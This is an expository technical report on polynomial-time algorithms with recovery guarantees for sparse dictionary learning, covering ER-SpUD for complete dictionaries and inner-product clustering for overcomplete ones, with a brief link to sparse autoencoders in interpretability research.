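# Polynomial-Time Algorithms with Guarantees for Recovering Overcomplete Sparse Dictionaries

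## The recovery problem and what counts as solving it

Dictionary learning, also called sparse coding in machine learning, is the problem of finding a set of unknown directions from data in which each data point mixes only a few of them. For instance, a small patch of a photograph may be close to a sum of a handful of edges and textures from a dictionary of thousands, and the task is to recover the dictionary from the patches alone. Engineers have used such dictionaries for denoising, edge detection and compression. More recently, researchers have used the same mathematics to study the internals of language models. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, treat dictionary learning as one of the basic models of low-dimensional structure in data, alongside principal component analysis and independent component analysis.

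In symbols, each sample is a vector y of n numbers, and

y = Ax.

The dictionary A is an n × m matrix whose columns, called atoms, have length one. The coefficient vector x has m entries, of which at most k are nonzero, and the positions of the nonzero entries form its support. The learner sees only N samples y, not A or the coefficient vectors. A model of real data would include a noise term, which many of the theorems leave out at first.

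A small example shows how sparsity can make the dictionary A recoverable. Take n = 2 and m = 3, with atoms a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If only the third coefficient is nonzero, with value 5, the sample is y = (3, 4). When every sample has a single active atom, the samples all fall on three lines through the origin, and the atoms can be read off a plot. With two active atoms per sample, sparsity no longer singles out A, because any two non-parallel vectors span the plane and can describe all the data just as sparsely. The point (3, 4), for example, is also 3a₁ + 4a₂. The number of active atoms has to be small compared with the dimension, and much of the theory concerns how small.

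### Order, sign and error

Even the easy plot leaves something open. A line through the origin carries no label and no arrow. Swapping two columns of A and the matching entries of x leaves every sample unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of an atom together with its coefficient: 5a₃ and (−5)(−a₃) are the same point. No algorithm can do better than recovery up to order and sign. (Without the unit-length convention the scale of each atom would be open too.)

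The usual measure of success ignores the order and signs of the columns. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, call two dictionaries column-wise ε-close if, after some reordering and sign changes, every column of one lies within distance ε of the corresponding column of the other. The column-wise error is the smallest such ε. Suppose an estimate of the plane dictionary has columns (0, −1), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The first and third match a₂ and a₁ exactly, up to sign, and the second is about 0.28 away from a₃, so the column-wise error is about 0.28. For unit vectors, a distance of ε corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − ε²/2, so an error of 0.1 means a cosine of 0.995. The measure is strict because the worst column determines the error, so an estimate with thousands of perfect columns and one useless one still has an error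 of about 1.4.

An algorithm solves the recovery problem if, with high probability, it outputs a dictionary within a small column-wise error of A and does so in polynomial time, meaning that the samples and computing steps it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A local guarantee requires a starting guess close to A, while a global guarantee requires no prior estimate.

### Conditions on the dictionary

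When m = n and A is invertible, the dictionary is complete, and decoding is trivial once A is known, since x = A⁻¹y. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gave the first guarantee for an efficient algorithm, but only for this square case. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is overcomplete. It allows a richer set of atoms, but Ax = y then has infinitely many solutions, and sparsity is the only basis for choosing among them.

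Most of the theorems state their limits on k as growth rates, which are hard to compare by eye. This report therefore compares them at a fixed size of n = 4,096 and m = 16,384, or four atoms per dimension. At this size, two scales that come up repeatedly are √n = 64 and √n/ln n ≈ 7.7. The numerical limits also depend on constant factors, which the theorems often leave unspecified. This report sets them all to 1 for illustration only, and the true thresholds could be much higher or lower.

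The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so the theorems require them to be nearly perpendicular. A dictionary is μ-incoherent if the inner product of any two distinct atoms is at most μ/√n in absolute value. With μ = 1 at the reference size, this bound is 1/64, so every pair of atoms is within one degree of perpendicular.

The condition is less exotic than it looks, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of two random unit vectors is a sum of n small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave something of size about 1/√n. Larger values are rare. A tail bound in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) puts the chance of exceeding t/√n at no more than 2exp(−t²/2) for Gaussian columns. There are about m²/2 pairs of atoms, so the largest inner product among them all should sit near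 t = 2√(ln m). The number of atoms enters only through the square root of a logarithm, which is why Arora and colleagues can remark that a random dictionary stays incoherent even with m = n¹⁰⁰. (They count any μ up to the order of log n as incoherent.)

For the reference size, this estimate gives μ of about 6 and a largest inner product near 0.1, so μ = 1 is a generous setting. It is also close to the lowest value any dictionary of this size could have. The Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest inner product among m unit vectors in n dimensions, gives μ = 0.87.

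### What is possible with a known dictionary

Suppose we know A and a sample y and want to find x. For arbitrary dictionaries, finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Brute-force search is also impractical, because at the reference size there are roughly 10⁹⁹ possible supports with 32 active atoms.

Basis pursuit replaces the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values, the ℓ₁ norm ‖x‖₁, and minimizes it subject to Ax = y. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. For the point (3, 4) in the plane example, 5a₃ has ℓ₁ norm 5 and 3a₁ + 4a₂ has ℓ₁ norm 7, so basis pursuit returns 5a₃, which is correct if one atom produced the sample but not if two did. Plumbley's *Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations* describes the geometry of such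 cases. Three atoms in the plane and their negatives form the corners of a hexagon, and basis pursuit recovers a two-atom mixture exactly when an edge of the hexagon joins the two signed atoms. Only six of the twelve signed pairs are joined by an edge, so basis pursuit fails for half of them.

Incoherence rules out such failures for small enough k, and the argument is short. Write M = μ/√n for the largest inner product. Any rival solution differs from x by a vector h with Ah = 0. Taking the inner product of Ah with atom aᵢ shows that |hᵢ| is at most M times the sum of the other entries' absolute values, and so at most M/(1 + M) times ‖h‖₁. Any k entries of h therefore hold at most a share kM/(1 + M) of the total, which is below one half when

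k < (1 + 1/M)/2.

Adding h to x can lower the ℓ₁ norm only on the support of x, by at most the ℓ₁ norm of h there. Off the support, it raises the norm by the ℓ₁ norm of the rest of h, which is larger. So x has the smallest norm, and basis pursuit finds it.

In the plane example, M = 0.8 and the bound is 1.125, so the guarantee covers only one active atom, which agrees with the hexagon. For small M, the bound is essentially √n/(2μ), which is how Arora and colleagues state it. At the reference size, this allows 32 active atoms. For a random dictionary, where μ is about 6, it would allow only 5.

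The square root is a real limitation of this approach, since the Welch bound stops μ from shrinking much further. Getting past it takes a different condition. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced what is now the restricted isometry property (RIP). A dictionary has it at sparsity k, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most k nonzero entries. In words, A nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. If this holds at sparsity 2k with δ < 1, two different k-sparse vectors can never produce the same sample, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and A cannot send it to zero. With δ below 1/3, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse x exactly.

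Incoherence implies RIP, but only for k on the order of √n/μ. Random dictionaries satisfy RIP for much larger k than this bound guarantees. One with independent Gaussian entries satisfies it with high probability when n ≥ C·k·ln(m/k) for some constant C, so k can grow almost in proportion to n. With C = 1, the reference size would permit about 1,900 active atoms.

That number needs more caution than the 32. For Gaussian matrices with twice as many columns as rows, Candes and Tao could prove recovery only up to k = 0.00023m, but in their experiments the same program worked until about 17% of the entries were nonzero, more than 700 times the proven limit. They described their numerical bounds as overly pessimistic.

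Checking RIP is also NP-hard in general, whereas checking incoherence only requires computing all the inner products. Explicit constructions that provably satisfy RIP much beyond k = √n have been very hard to find. But if the support of x is random and recovery only has to work for most supports, much milder coherence conditions allow k to be nearly linear in n again.

An algorithm that has to find A itself should be measured against these two sparsity levels, √n/(2μ) under incoherence and k nearly linear in n under RIP. They are not strict upper limits, because a learner can average over many samples, while basis pursuit must decode each one separately.

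### Why the theorems assume a generative model

When A is unknown, conditions on the dictionary alone cannot guarantee recovery. An atom that never appears in the data cannot be recovered, and two atoms that always appear together in the same proportion cannot be distinguished from a single atom. Arora and colleagues note that if the coefficients were dense and Gaussian, the data would determine A only up to a rotation. Every theorem therefore assumes a generative model, a probability distribution for x, and its guarantee holds for data from that distribution.

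Spielman and colleagues use the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which each entry of x is nonzero independently with probability θ and the nonzero values are standard normal. The number of active atoms varies between samples, and its average, θm, corresponds to k.

The other common choice is to draw the support as a random subset of k positions and fill it with independent values that are bounded and symmetric around zero, such as +1 or −1 with equal probability. Arora and colleagues relax the symmetry condition slightly, requiring the nonzero values to have mean zero and magnitude between 1 and a constant C. Their supports need only avoid strong correlations among small groups of atoms.

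In the proofs, keeping the nonzero coefficients away from zero ensures that every active atom noticeably changes its sample, whereas a Gaussian coefficient can be so close to zero that its atom has almost no effect. Mean-zero signs make unwanted cross terms cancel when an algorithm averages over samples.

A model also gives meaning to sample complexity, the number of samples a theorem requires. At a minimum, every atom must appear at least once. If each atom is active with probability k/m, this takes about (m/k)·ln m samples, or roughly 5,000 at the reference size with k = 32. Published algorithms need many more. Even with enough samples to make the factorization unique, it can still be hard to compute.

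### The cycle, and the heuristics that came first

Each half of the problem is easy given the other. Basis pursuit finds the coefficients if A is known, and least squares finds A if the coefficient vectors are known, because y = Ax is then an ordinary linear regression. But the learner starts with neither, a problem Arora and colleagues call a "cyclic dependence". The algorithms with guarantees differ mainly in how they break this dependence.

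Practitioners were learning dictionaries before any algorithm had guarantees. Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed the first well-known method while studying how the visual cortex represents images. The atoms it learned from images often resembled Gabor filters, which are small oriented wave patterns used in image processing. The method of optimal directions (MOD) and K-SVD followed. All of these methods guess a dictionary, estimate the coefficients for that guess, update the dictionary to fit those coefficients, and repeat. K-SVD is still in use, and *DB-KSVD* (2025) scales it up to high-dimensional embeddings from modern models.

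These heuristics often work, but proving that they do is difficult. If the first guess is far from A, basis pursuit can return coefficients that are far from the true ones, and the error carries into the next update. The iteration can also settle on a dictionary whose atoms are not incoherent, which makes sparse decoding unreliable.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, mostly use a different heuristic. Their samples are activations, the vectors that a layer of a language model produces for each piece of text. Under a common hypothesis called superposition, a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions, with only a few active at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is the structure assumed in overcomplete sparse coding.

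A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active hidden units. In the notation above, with y as the activation,

f(y) = σ(W_enc y + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec f(y) + b_dec.

The function σ enforces or encourages sparsity, for example by setting negative values to zero or keeping only the k largest. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖y − ŷ‖², often with an added penalty on the hidden values. Apart from the offset b_dec, the reconstruction has the form Ax, so researchers interpret the columns of the decoder matrix W_dec as atoms and f(y) as the coefficient vector.

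Interpretability researchers want recovery because they attach meanings to individual atoms, such as a topic or a syntactic pattern, and amplify or suppress those atoms to steer the model. If an atom is an accident of one training run, so is its interpretation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites earlier evidence that sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same data can end up with different dictionaries and coefficients.

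Nobody knows the true atoms of a language model, so Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between independent runs, up to order and sign. This is weaker than a small column-wise error because two runs could produce the same wrong dictionary. If the runs disagree, though, at least one of them is wrong.

A learned dictionary can reconstruct the data well without recovering A. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats recovery of a particular latent structure as a separate endpoint from the reconstruction and sparsity that training optimizes. In the plane example, if a₁ and a₂ are usually active together at equal strength, a learned column along (1, 1)/√2 reconstructs those samples perfectly with one active unit instead of two. This column then scores better on the training objective, even though its direction is not in A.

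## Complete dictionaries recovered by linear programming

Spielman and colleagues broke the cycle for complete dictionaries by reading the data row by row. If the N samples are the columns of a matrix Y and their coefficient vectors are the columns of X, then Y = AX. Row i of X lists the coefficient of atom i in every sample, and most of these are zero. Because A is invertible, the rows of X are weighted sums of the rows of Y and vice versa, so the two matrices have the same row space, the set of all weighted sums wᵀY. The learner can therefore determine this space exactly from Y, without knowing A.

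### The sparsest vectors in the row space

If each coefficient is nonzero with probability θ, a row of X has about θN nonzero entries. A weighted sum of two rows is nonzero almost everywhere either row is, so it has about 2θN nonzero entries when θ is small. Adding more rows increases that number. So the n rows of X should be the sparsest vectors in the row space, up to scale, and finding those vectors amounts to finding X.

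A combination of several rows of X could be as sparse as a single row only if entries cancelled. Where several rows are nonzero in the same sample, some choice of weights might make their sum zero. But the coefficients have random signs, and by a theorem of Paul Erdős a fixed weighted sum of two or more random signs is zero with probability at most one half. Spielman and colleagues apply this bound to every set of s rows. There are at most nˢ such sets, and the probability that some combination of the rows in a given set is too sparse shrinks like exp(−c·s·θN) for a constant c. The product of these two quantities is small once θN exceeds a large enough multiple of log n. Then, with high probability, every row of X has at most (10/9)θN nonzero entries, while every combination of two or more rows has at least (11/9)θN.

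The uniqueness theorem assumes that N is at least Cn log n and that θ lies between 1/n and a small constant. Then, with high probability, any factorization of Y whose coefficient matrix has no row denser than the densest row of X is the original one, up to order, sign and scale. Earlier uniqueness results assumed k + 1 samples for every possible support. With n = 4,096 and k = 8, that would be about 10²⁵ samples, whereas n ln n is about 34,000. When θ is near 1/n, on the order of n log n samples are also necessary for every atom to appear.

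The theorem covers k up to a constant fraction of n, far larger than √n, but it gives no efficient way to find the sparse rows.

### ER-SpUD

As in basis pursuit, Spielman and colleagues minimize an ℓ₁ norm, here that of wᵀY. On its own this has the useless solution w = 0. They exclude it with a linear constraint, rᵀw = 1, where the vector r comes from the data. Their algorithm, ER-SpUD (Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries), has these steps:

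1. Choose r, either one sample or the sum of two samples.
2. Solve the linear program "minimize ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1" and store wᵀY as a candidate row.
3. Repeat for every sample, or for every pair in a random pairing of the samples.
4. Go through the candidates from sparsest to densest, keeping each one that is linearly independent of those already kept, until there are n.
5. Stack the kept rows to form X and solve Y = AX for A.

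The algorithm can succeed even if many of the linear programs fail, because it only needs to find each row of X at least once. A candidate that is not a row of X is a mixture of rows, so it is denser than all of them, and the greedy selection in step 4 skips it.

Whether it does depends on r. Substitute z = Aᵀw and b = A⁻¹r. Then wᵀY = wᵀAX = zᵀX and rᵀw = bᵀz, and the program becomes

minimize ‖zᵀX‖₁ subject to bᵀz = 1.

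Nobody can run this version because X and b are unknown, but it has the same solutions and is much easier to analyze. It does not contain the dictionary A, so the guarantee covers every invertible A, including those whose atoms are far from perpendicular. If r is a sample Ax, then b is x. The program recovers row j exactly when the only nonzero entry of the optimal z is in position j.

If X preserved ℓ₁ norms, so that ‖zᵀX‖₁ = c‖z‖₁ for every z, then putting all the weight on the entry of b with the largest magnitude would minimize ‖zᵀX‖₁ subject to bᵀz = 1. With b = (2, 1, −1), for example, z = (½, 0, 0) gives a norm of c/2, while z = (0, 1, 0) gives c. The program would therefore return the row of the atom with the largest coefficient in r. With b = (1, 1, −1), using any one of the three atoms gives c, and so does an even mixture of them, so there is a tie.

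The actual X preserves ℓ₁ norms only approximately, so if the two largest entries of b are nearly equal in absolute value, the solution may correspond to the wrong one. The proof therefore requires the second-largest entry of b to be at most 1 − γ times the largest, in absolute value, for some gap γ. Spielman and colleagues first show that z is zero wherever b is zero. Entries of z outside the support of b contribute nothing to the constraint, and they can reduce the objective only in samples that contain an atom from that support. If b has at most 1/(8θ) nonzero entries, such samples are likely to make up less than a quarter of the data, and the extra entries then increase the objective overall. This reduces the problem to a submatrix of X with s rows, one for each atom active in r. Most of its columns have at most one nonzero entry, so it nearly preserves ℓ₁ norms. As long as θs < γ/8,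 the solution z is nonzero only where b has its largest entry in absolute value.

Since s is about θn, the condition is roughly θ²n < γ. For one sample with Gaussian coefficients, the gap is typically about 1/log n, which allows θ up to order 1/√(n log n). If all nonzero coefficients are +1 or −1, one sample has no gap, but summing two samples can create one. When the two share exactly one active atom, with the same sign, b has one entry of size 2 and its other nonzero entries have size 1. The gap is then one half for every n, and the limit on θ improves to order 1/√n.

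### Why the constraint has to come from the data

Michael Zibulevsky and Barak Pearlmutter had already proposed looking for sparse vectors in the row space to separate mixed signals, but their constraint on the length of w made the problem nonconvex. Gottlieb and Neylon (2010), in *Matrix sparsification and the sparse null space problem*, studied the general task of making a matrix sparse by recombining its rows. Their algorithm uses the same kind of linear program as ER-SpUD, but takes r from the standard basis vectors e₁, ..., eₙ, which fixes one entry of w at 1.

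This can fail even when A is perfectly conditioned. A normalized Hadamard matrix has orthonormal columns, and all its entries are ±1/√n. With r = eⱼ, the vector b = A⁻¹eⱼ is row j of A, so b is fully dense and has no gap because all its entries have the same size. If r is instead a sample, b is a sparse coefficient vector for any A, and Spielman and colleagues' guarantee applies to the Hadamard matrix too.

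### The √n limit

ER-SpUD cannot handle much denser coefficients. To see why, suppose b has θn nonzero entries, all of size 1. A correct solution puts all its weight on one atom. The matching row of X is nonzero in a fraction θ of samples, so if its nonzero entries also have size 1, the objective averages θ per sample.

A wrong solution can spread the weight evenly over all the atoms in b, so that the nonzero entries of z are ±1/(θn). A typical sample contains about θ · θn = θ²n of these atoms. If that number is well above 1, their random signs partly cancel and leave a sum of about √(θ²n) = θ√n. Dividing by θn gives an objective value of about 1/√n per sample. Once θ exceeds 1/√n, or equivalently k exceeds √n, this wrong solution has a lower objective value than any single row.

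For n = 4,096 and k = 128, the objective value is 0.031 for one row and about 0.012 for the even spread. Doubling one entry of b by summing two samples would halve the one-row value, but it would still exceed the value for the even spread. At k = 32, cancellation is rare and the two values are nearly tied, at 0.0078 and 0.0069. Doubling the entry then lowers the one-row value to 0.0039, compared with about 0.006 for spreading the weight over all the atoms in the pair.

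Spielman and colleagues prove a matching failure theorem. If θ is at least a large constant times √(log n / n) and N exceeds a multiple of n log n, a linear program with one sample as r almost never returns a row of X. The additional √(log n) arises because the largest coefficient in a sample can be about that large, which lowers the objective value of the one-row solution by the same factor. They note that a nearly identical result holds for pairs. Collecting more data does not help, because the objective values of the one-row solution and the competing solution both grow in proportion to N.

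With every constant set to 1 and n = 4,096, the linear programs work up to k ≈ 22 with single samples and up to k = 64 with pairs, and they fail from k ≈ 185. The limit is specific to this family of linear programs, since later nonconvex methods recover complete dictionaries with k proportional to n.

### The guarantee and the experiments

The recovery theorem for single samples shows that ER-SpUD finds every row of X with probability approaching one when the coefficients are Bernoulli-Gaussian, θ is between 2/n and a constant times 1/√(n log n), and N is of order n² log² n. The theorem for pairs raises the limit on θ to order 1/√n. It also allows any symmetric coefficient distribution whose tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's and whose typical magnitude is not too small, such as equally likely values of ±1. Both guarantees are global and exact, so the column-wise error is zero.

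The pair version runs in polynomial time, but it is too slow to run in practice at n = 4,096. With the constant set to 1, the sample requirement of n² ln² n is about 1.2 billion. The algorithm would then solve about 580 million linear programs, each with 4,096 unknowns and a sum of 1.2 billion absolute values to minimize.

In simulations, the algorithm needed far fewer than n² ln² n samples. Spielman and colleagues drew square Gaussian dictionaries with n from 10 to 60, gave each sample between 1 and 10 active atoms, and used N = 5n ln n samples. For n = 60 that is about 1,200 samples, compared with 60,000 for n² ln² n. They measured the total error over the dictionary relative to its size, averaged over ten trials. ER-SpUD had a sharp boundary between settings with almost no error and settings where it failed completely. A variant that forces each new row to be independent of those already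 found performed best, solving almost every case except n = 10 with six or more active atoms.

K-SVD and an online dictionary-learning method sometimes got stuck in wrong solutions even on fairly sparse problems, although each was judged by the best of five random restarts. A Newton-type method for source separation handled denser coefficients than ER-SpUD at small n but was less precise as n grew. These problems are very small, and √60 is only about 8, so the results are little evidence of how the sparsity limit grows with n.

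### From n² to n log n samples

The gap between theory and simulation led Spielman and colleagues to conjecture that order n log n samples are enough. Their proof required n² log² n, mostly because it needs ‖vᵀX‖₁ to be close to its average for every vector v at once. The standard way to show this is to take a fine grid of about exp(n log n) vectors and add up their failure probabilities. Each probability is around exp(−cN/n), so the sum is small only if N exceeds a multiple of n² log n. Unbounded coefficients add another logarithmic factor.

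This overcounts heavily, because neighboring grid points tend to fail together. *Dictionary Learning with Few Samples and Matrix Concentration* (Luh and Vu, 2015) groups the points into clusters and counts each cluster roughly once, which reduces the number of samples this step requires to n log⁴ n. The paper concludes from this that ER-SpUD itself needs only n log⁴ n samples, or about 20 million for n = 4,096. In its simulations, raising N from 5n log n to 5n² log² n brought no real improvement.

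They also gave a much simpler algorithm for the sparsest case, where θ = c/n and many samples contain only one atom. The algorithm groups samples that are multiples of each other and takes any direction with more than two samples as an atom. It needs only order n log n samples and ran easily for n = 500.

The conclusion about ER-SpUD was wrong as stated. Błasiok and Nelson (2016), in *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm*, found that Luh and Vu had improved one condition in the original proof but relied on others that still needed about n² samples. One of these was a real obstacle, caused by the random pairing of samples. If θ = 1/n, each atom appears in about N/n samples, and the expected number of random pairs in which both samples contain a given atom is about N/n². With far fewer than n² samples, most atoms have no such pair.

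Błasiok and Nelson used this to prove that the unmodified pair algorithm fails. They took coefficients of ±1 and θ of order (log n)/n, and considered the atom that appears in the most samples, whose row has the largest ℓ₁ norm. If no pair gives that atom an entry of size 2, then for every pair that contains it, some other atom gives a solution with a lower objective value, so the algorithm never recovers its row. The algorithm therefore needs about n^1.99 samples to have even a small chance of success. They suspected that Luh and Vu's bound could still hold for Gaussian coefficients.

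Trying all N(N − 1)/2 pairs fixes this. An atom that appears in a few dozen samples then appears in both samples of hundreds of pairs, and in some of those pairs it is the only atom the two samples share. Adamczak (2016), in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm*, and, independently, Błasiok and Nelson proved that this version succeeds with order n log n samples for θ up to order 1/√n. Both observed that the proof only has to control the sums of two samples that the algorithm uses, whereas the original argument covered every sparse b, of which there are exponentially many. Adamczak's proof is simpler, while Błasiok and Nelson's also shows that N scales as n log(n/δ), where δ is the allowed failure probability.

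So the conjecture holds for a slightly modified algorithm. Adamczak notes that using all pairs takes longer for a fixed N. But at the sample sizes in the theorems, both versions solve the same number of linear programs, about 580 million for n = 4,096, and each program in the modified version is 34,000 times smaller. That is still far too many programs to run, but the number of samples required falls from 1.2 billion to 34,000.

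### Noise and extra atoms

ER-SpUD relies on exact zeros. If Y = AX + E with noise E, every vector wᵀY in the row space of Y includes the term wᵀE, which is usually nonzero in all N positions. The rows of X are then no longer in the row space, and the greedy selection has no zeros to count. Rounding small entries to zero might work for very weak noise, but if A is close to singular, isolating one atom requires a large w, which amplifies the noise. None of the theorems above cover noisy data, and Spielman and colleagues list exactness as one of the method's two clear limitations.

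The other limitation is that the dictionary must be square. This is not a serious problem when there are fewer atoms than dimensions. Luh and Vu add random columns to A and random sparse rows to X, run ER-SpUD on the enlarged data, and discard the additions at the end. But as Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014) point out, most applications have more atoms than dimensions, and in that case the approach fails at its first step.

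To produce row j of X from the data, the learner needs a vector w that has inner product 1 with atom j and 0 with every other atom. At the reference size, the 16,383 other atoms span all 4,096 dimensions unless the dictionary is very unusual, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. The rows of X are then not in the row space of Y, however many samples there are. Under incoherence, w = aⱼ nearly meets these conditions, since its inner products with the other atoms are small. Applied to a sample, it gives the coefficient of atom j plus a small contribution from every other active atom, so almost no entry of the resulting row is exactly zero.

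## Overcomplete dictionaries recovered by clustering samples that share an atom

When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, no weighted sum of the data isolates one coefficient exactly, so a learner has to use approximate evidence. Arora and colleagues get this evidence by comparing pairs of samples. The inner product of two samples is usually large if they share an atom and small if they don't. A learner that can gather all the samples containing a given atom can estimate the atom from them, without first guessing a dictionary or decoding any samples.

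### The inner product of two samples

Take two samples y = Ax and y′ = Ax′ with supports S and S′. Multiplying out gives

⟨y, y′⟩ = Σ xᵢx′ⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, with i running over S and j over S′.

This sum has k² terms. Suppose for simplicity that every nonzero coefficient is +1 or −1. If both samples contain atom i, the term xᵢx′ᵢ⟨aᵢ, aᵢ⟩ is +1 or −1. A term with two different atoms has magnitude at most μ/√n, which is 1/64 at the reference size.

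When the supports are disjoint, only the small terms remain. Their sum is at most k²μ/√n, even if they all have the same sign. At the reference size, this bound stays below 1/2 for up to 5 active atoms. But the coefficients have random signs, so the terms mostly cancel and leave a sum of about kμ/√n. For k = 7 this is 0.11, compared with a worst case of 0.77.

The proof has to show that large sums are rare, and the usual tail bounds do not apply because the same 2k signs appear in all k² terms. Arora and colleagues use the Hanson-Wright inequality, which covers this situation. For a vector z of independent, well-behaved variables with mean zero and variance one, and a symmetric matrix M,

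Pr(|zᵀMz − tr M| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−c · min(t²/‖M‖_F², t/‖M‖)).

Here ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and ‖M‖ is the largest singular value. Let z list the k nonzero coefficients of x followed by those of x′, and let the off-diagonal blocks of M contain half of each inner product ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩. Then zᵀMz equals ⟨y, y′⟩, M has trace zero, and both norms are at most kμ/√(2n). With t = 1/2, both expressions in the minimum exceed a large multiple of log n if kμ < √n/(C′ log n) for a large enough constant C′. The probability of a misleading pair is then below a high power of 1/n, which is small enough to rule out such pairs in the whole data set.

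The logarithm in this condition comes from the expression t/‖M‖. It is needed for some dictionaries, such as those in which the relevant inner products all equal +μ/√n. The sum is then (Σxᵢ)(Σx′ⱼ)μ/√n, and a product of two random sums is large more often than a sum of k² independent terms. With k = 7 at the reference size, this sum exceeds 1/2 with probability 0.4%. For a typical mix of signs, a normal approximation gives a probability of about one in 200,000.

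If the supports share exactly one atom, the inner product is +1 or −1 plus the same small interference, so its magnitude exceeds 1/2. If they share two atoms, one can contribute +1 and the other −1, which cancel and make the supports look disjoint. A large inner product is therefore reliable evidence of a shared atom, but supports can also share atoms when the inner product is small.

### The connection graph and its overlapping clusters

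Arora and colleagues build a connection graph whose nodes are the samples, and join two samples whenever |⟨y, y′⟩| > 1/2. Under the sparsity condition, every edge joins samples with a common atom. Few pairs with a common atom lack an edge, since for k = 7 and random supports at the reference size, about 0.3% of pairs share an atom and about 0.1% of those share more than one.

The samples that contain atom i form a dense cluster in this graph. Each sample belongs to k clusters; if it belonged to only one, finding the clusters would be routine. An edge indicates that two samples share an atom, but not which one. Three samples can all be connected to each other without having an atom common to all three, as with the supports {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Methods for finding overlapping communities in social networks already existed, but their running time grows faster than any polynomial in k.

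The solution is to count the common neighbors of three samples. Suppose all three contain atom i. A new sample contains i and none of their other atoms with probability at least k/(2m), and it then has an edge to all three. If the three have no atom in common, the new sample must contain at least two of their atoms to have an edge to each of them. It can share a different atom with each, which has probability at most k⁶/m³. It can also contain one atom that two of them share and another from the third, which has probability at most 3k³(a + b + c)/m², where a, b and c are the sizes of the three pairwise overlaps.

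With k = 7 and about 53 million samples, which is (m²/k²) ln m, three samples with a common atom should have at least 11,000 common neighbors. Three samples that overlap only in pairs, like the triangle above, should have at most about 610. The algorithm puts its threshold at Nk/(10m), here about 2,300, and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random edge (u, v).
2. Collect every sample w for which u, v and w have at least the threshold number of common neighbors.
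3. Repeat for order m log² m edges.
4. Delete any collected set if a strictly smaller one contains the same u and v.

If u and v share only atom i, step 2 returns exactly the cluster of atom i. If they share i and j, it returns the union of both clusters. Step 4 removes this union because another edge will have produced the cluster of i alone, which is smaller and also contains u and v. The procedure repeats enough times that every atom gets at least one edge whose endpoints share only that atom.

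The test requires k⁶/m³ to be well below k/m, or k well below m^(2/5). Testing larger groups of ℓ samples relaxes this limit. A new sample shares a different atom with each of the ℓ samples with probability of order (k²/m)^ℓ, which is well below k/m when k is well below m^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1)). The exponent is 2/5 for ℓ = 3, 3/7 for ℓ = 4, and approaches 1/2 as ℓ grows. A new sample can also intersect all ℓ supports through fewer than ℓ atoms, but then at least one of those atoms must lie in two of the supports. The supports have small overlaps, so this can happen in few ways.

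### From a cluster to its atom

About half the samples in a cluster contain +aᵢ and half contain −aᵢ, so averaging them directly does not work. The algorithm first separates them by sign, again using inner products. When two samples in the cluster share only atom i, the sign of their inner product is the sign of xᵢx′ᵢ. The algorithm picks one sample as a reference and compares the others with it, either directly or through a third sample. It then averages the larger of the two sign groups. The other atoms have mean-zero coefficients and cancel, so the average points along aᵢ.

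The other k − 1 atoms in each sample act as noise, and each cluster needs about k log m/ε² samples to reach error ε. In the example with 53 million samples, each cluster has about 23,000 members, which gives an error near 0.08 if the constants are 1.

Arora and colleagues also analyze a method that estimates aᵢ by the cluster's top singular vector, the direction of greatest variance. This works because every sample in the cluster has a component along aᵢ, while the other atoms spread their variance over many directions. The nonzero coefficients do not need to have mean zero. The error is of order max(kμ/√n, √(k/m)), about 0.11 for k = 7, and more samples do not reduce it. K-SVD also updates atoms with a top singular vector, so the analysis gives some insight into why K-SVD works, although K-SVD selects the samples for each atom using its current estimate of the dictionary.

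Plain averaging needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², so each additional decimal digit of accuracy requires a hundred times more data. The refinement step, a form of alternating minimization, avoids this when there is no noise. It starts from estimates bⱼ that are all guaranteed to be within 1/(100k) of the true atoms and takes the support of each sample to be the atoms with |⟨y, bⱼ⟩| > 1/2. It then fits the coefficients by least squares, subtracts the estimated contributions of all atoms except one, and averages what is left to update the estimate of that atom. The interference that remains after the subtraction is proportional to the current error. Each round reduces the error by a constant factor, so reaching accuracy ε takes only order log(1/ε) rounds.

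### The main theorem at the reference size

Put together, the steps give a global guarantee. For a μ-incoherent dictionary and

k ≤ c · min(m^(2/5), √n/(μ log n)),

the algorithm returns a dictionary with column-wise error at most ε, with high probability, from order

(m²/k²) log m + mk² log m + m log m · log(1/ε)

samples. The first term pays for the clustering, the second for a start accurate enough to refine, and the third for the refinement. The clustering uses only a threshold on inner products, so it also tolerates Gaussian noise, unlike ER-SpUD with its exact zeros. The dependence on accuracy then goes back to 1/ε², which no algorithm can avoid, since estimating even a single noisy vector takes that many samples.

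At the reference size, m^(2/5) is about 48 and √n/(μ ln n) is 7.7, so the second term limits k to 7 if C′ = 1. That value of C′ is generous, because the proof requires zero false edges and at k = 7 about one disjoint pair in 200,000 would produce one.

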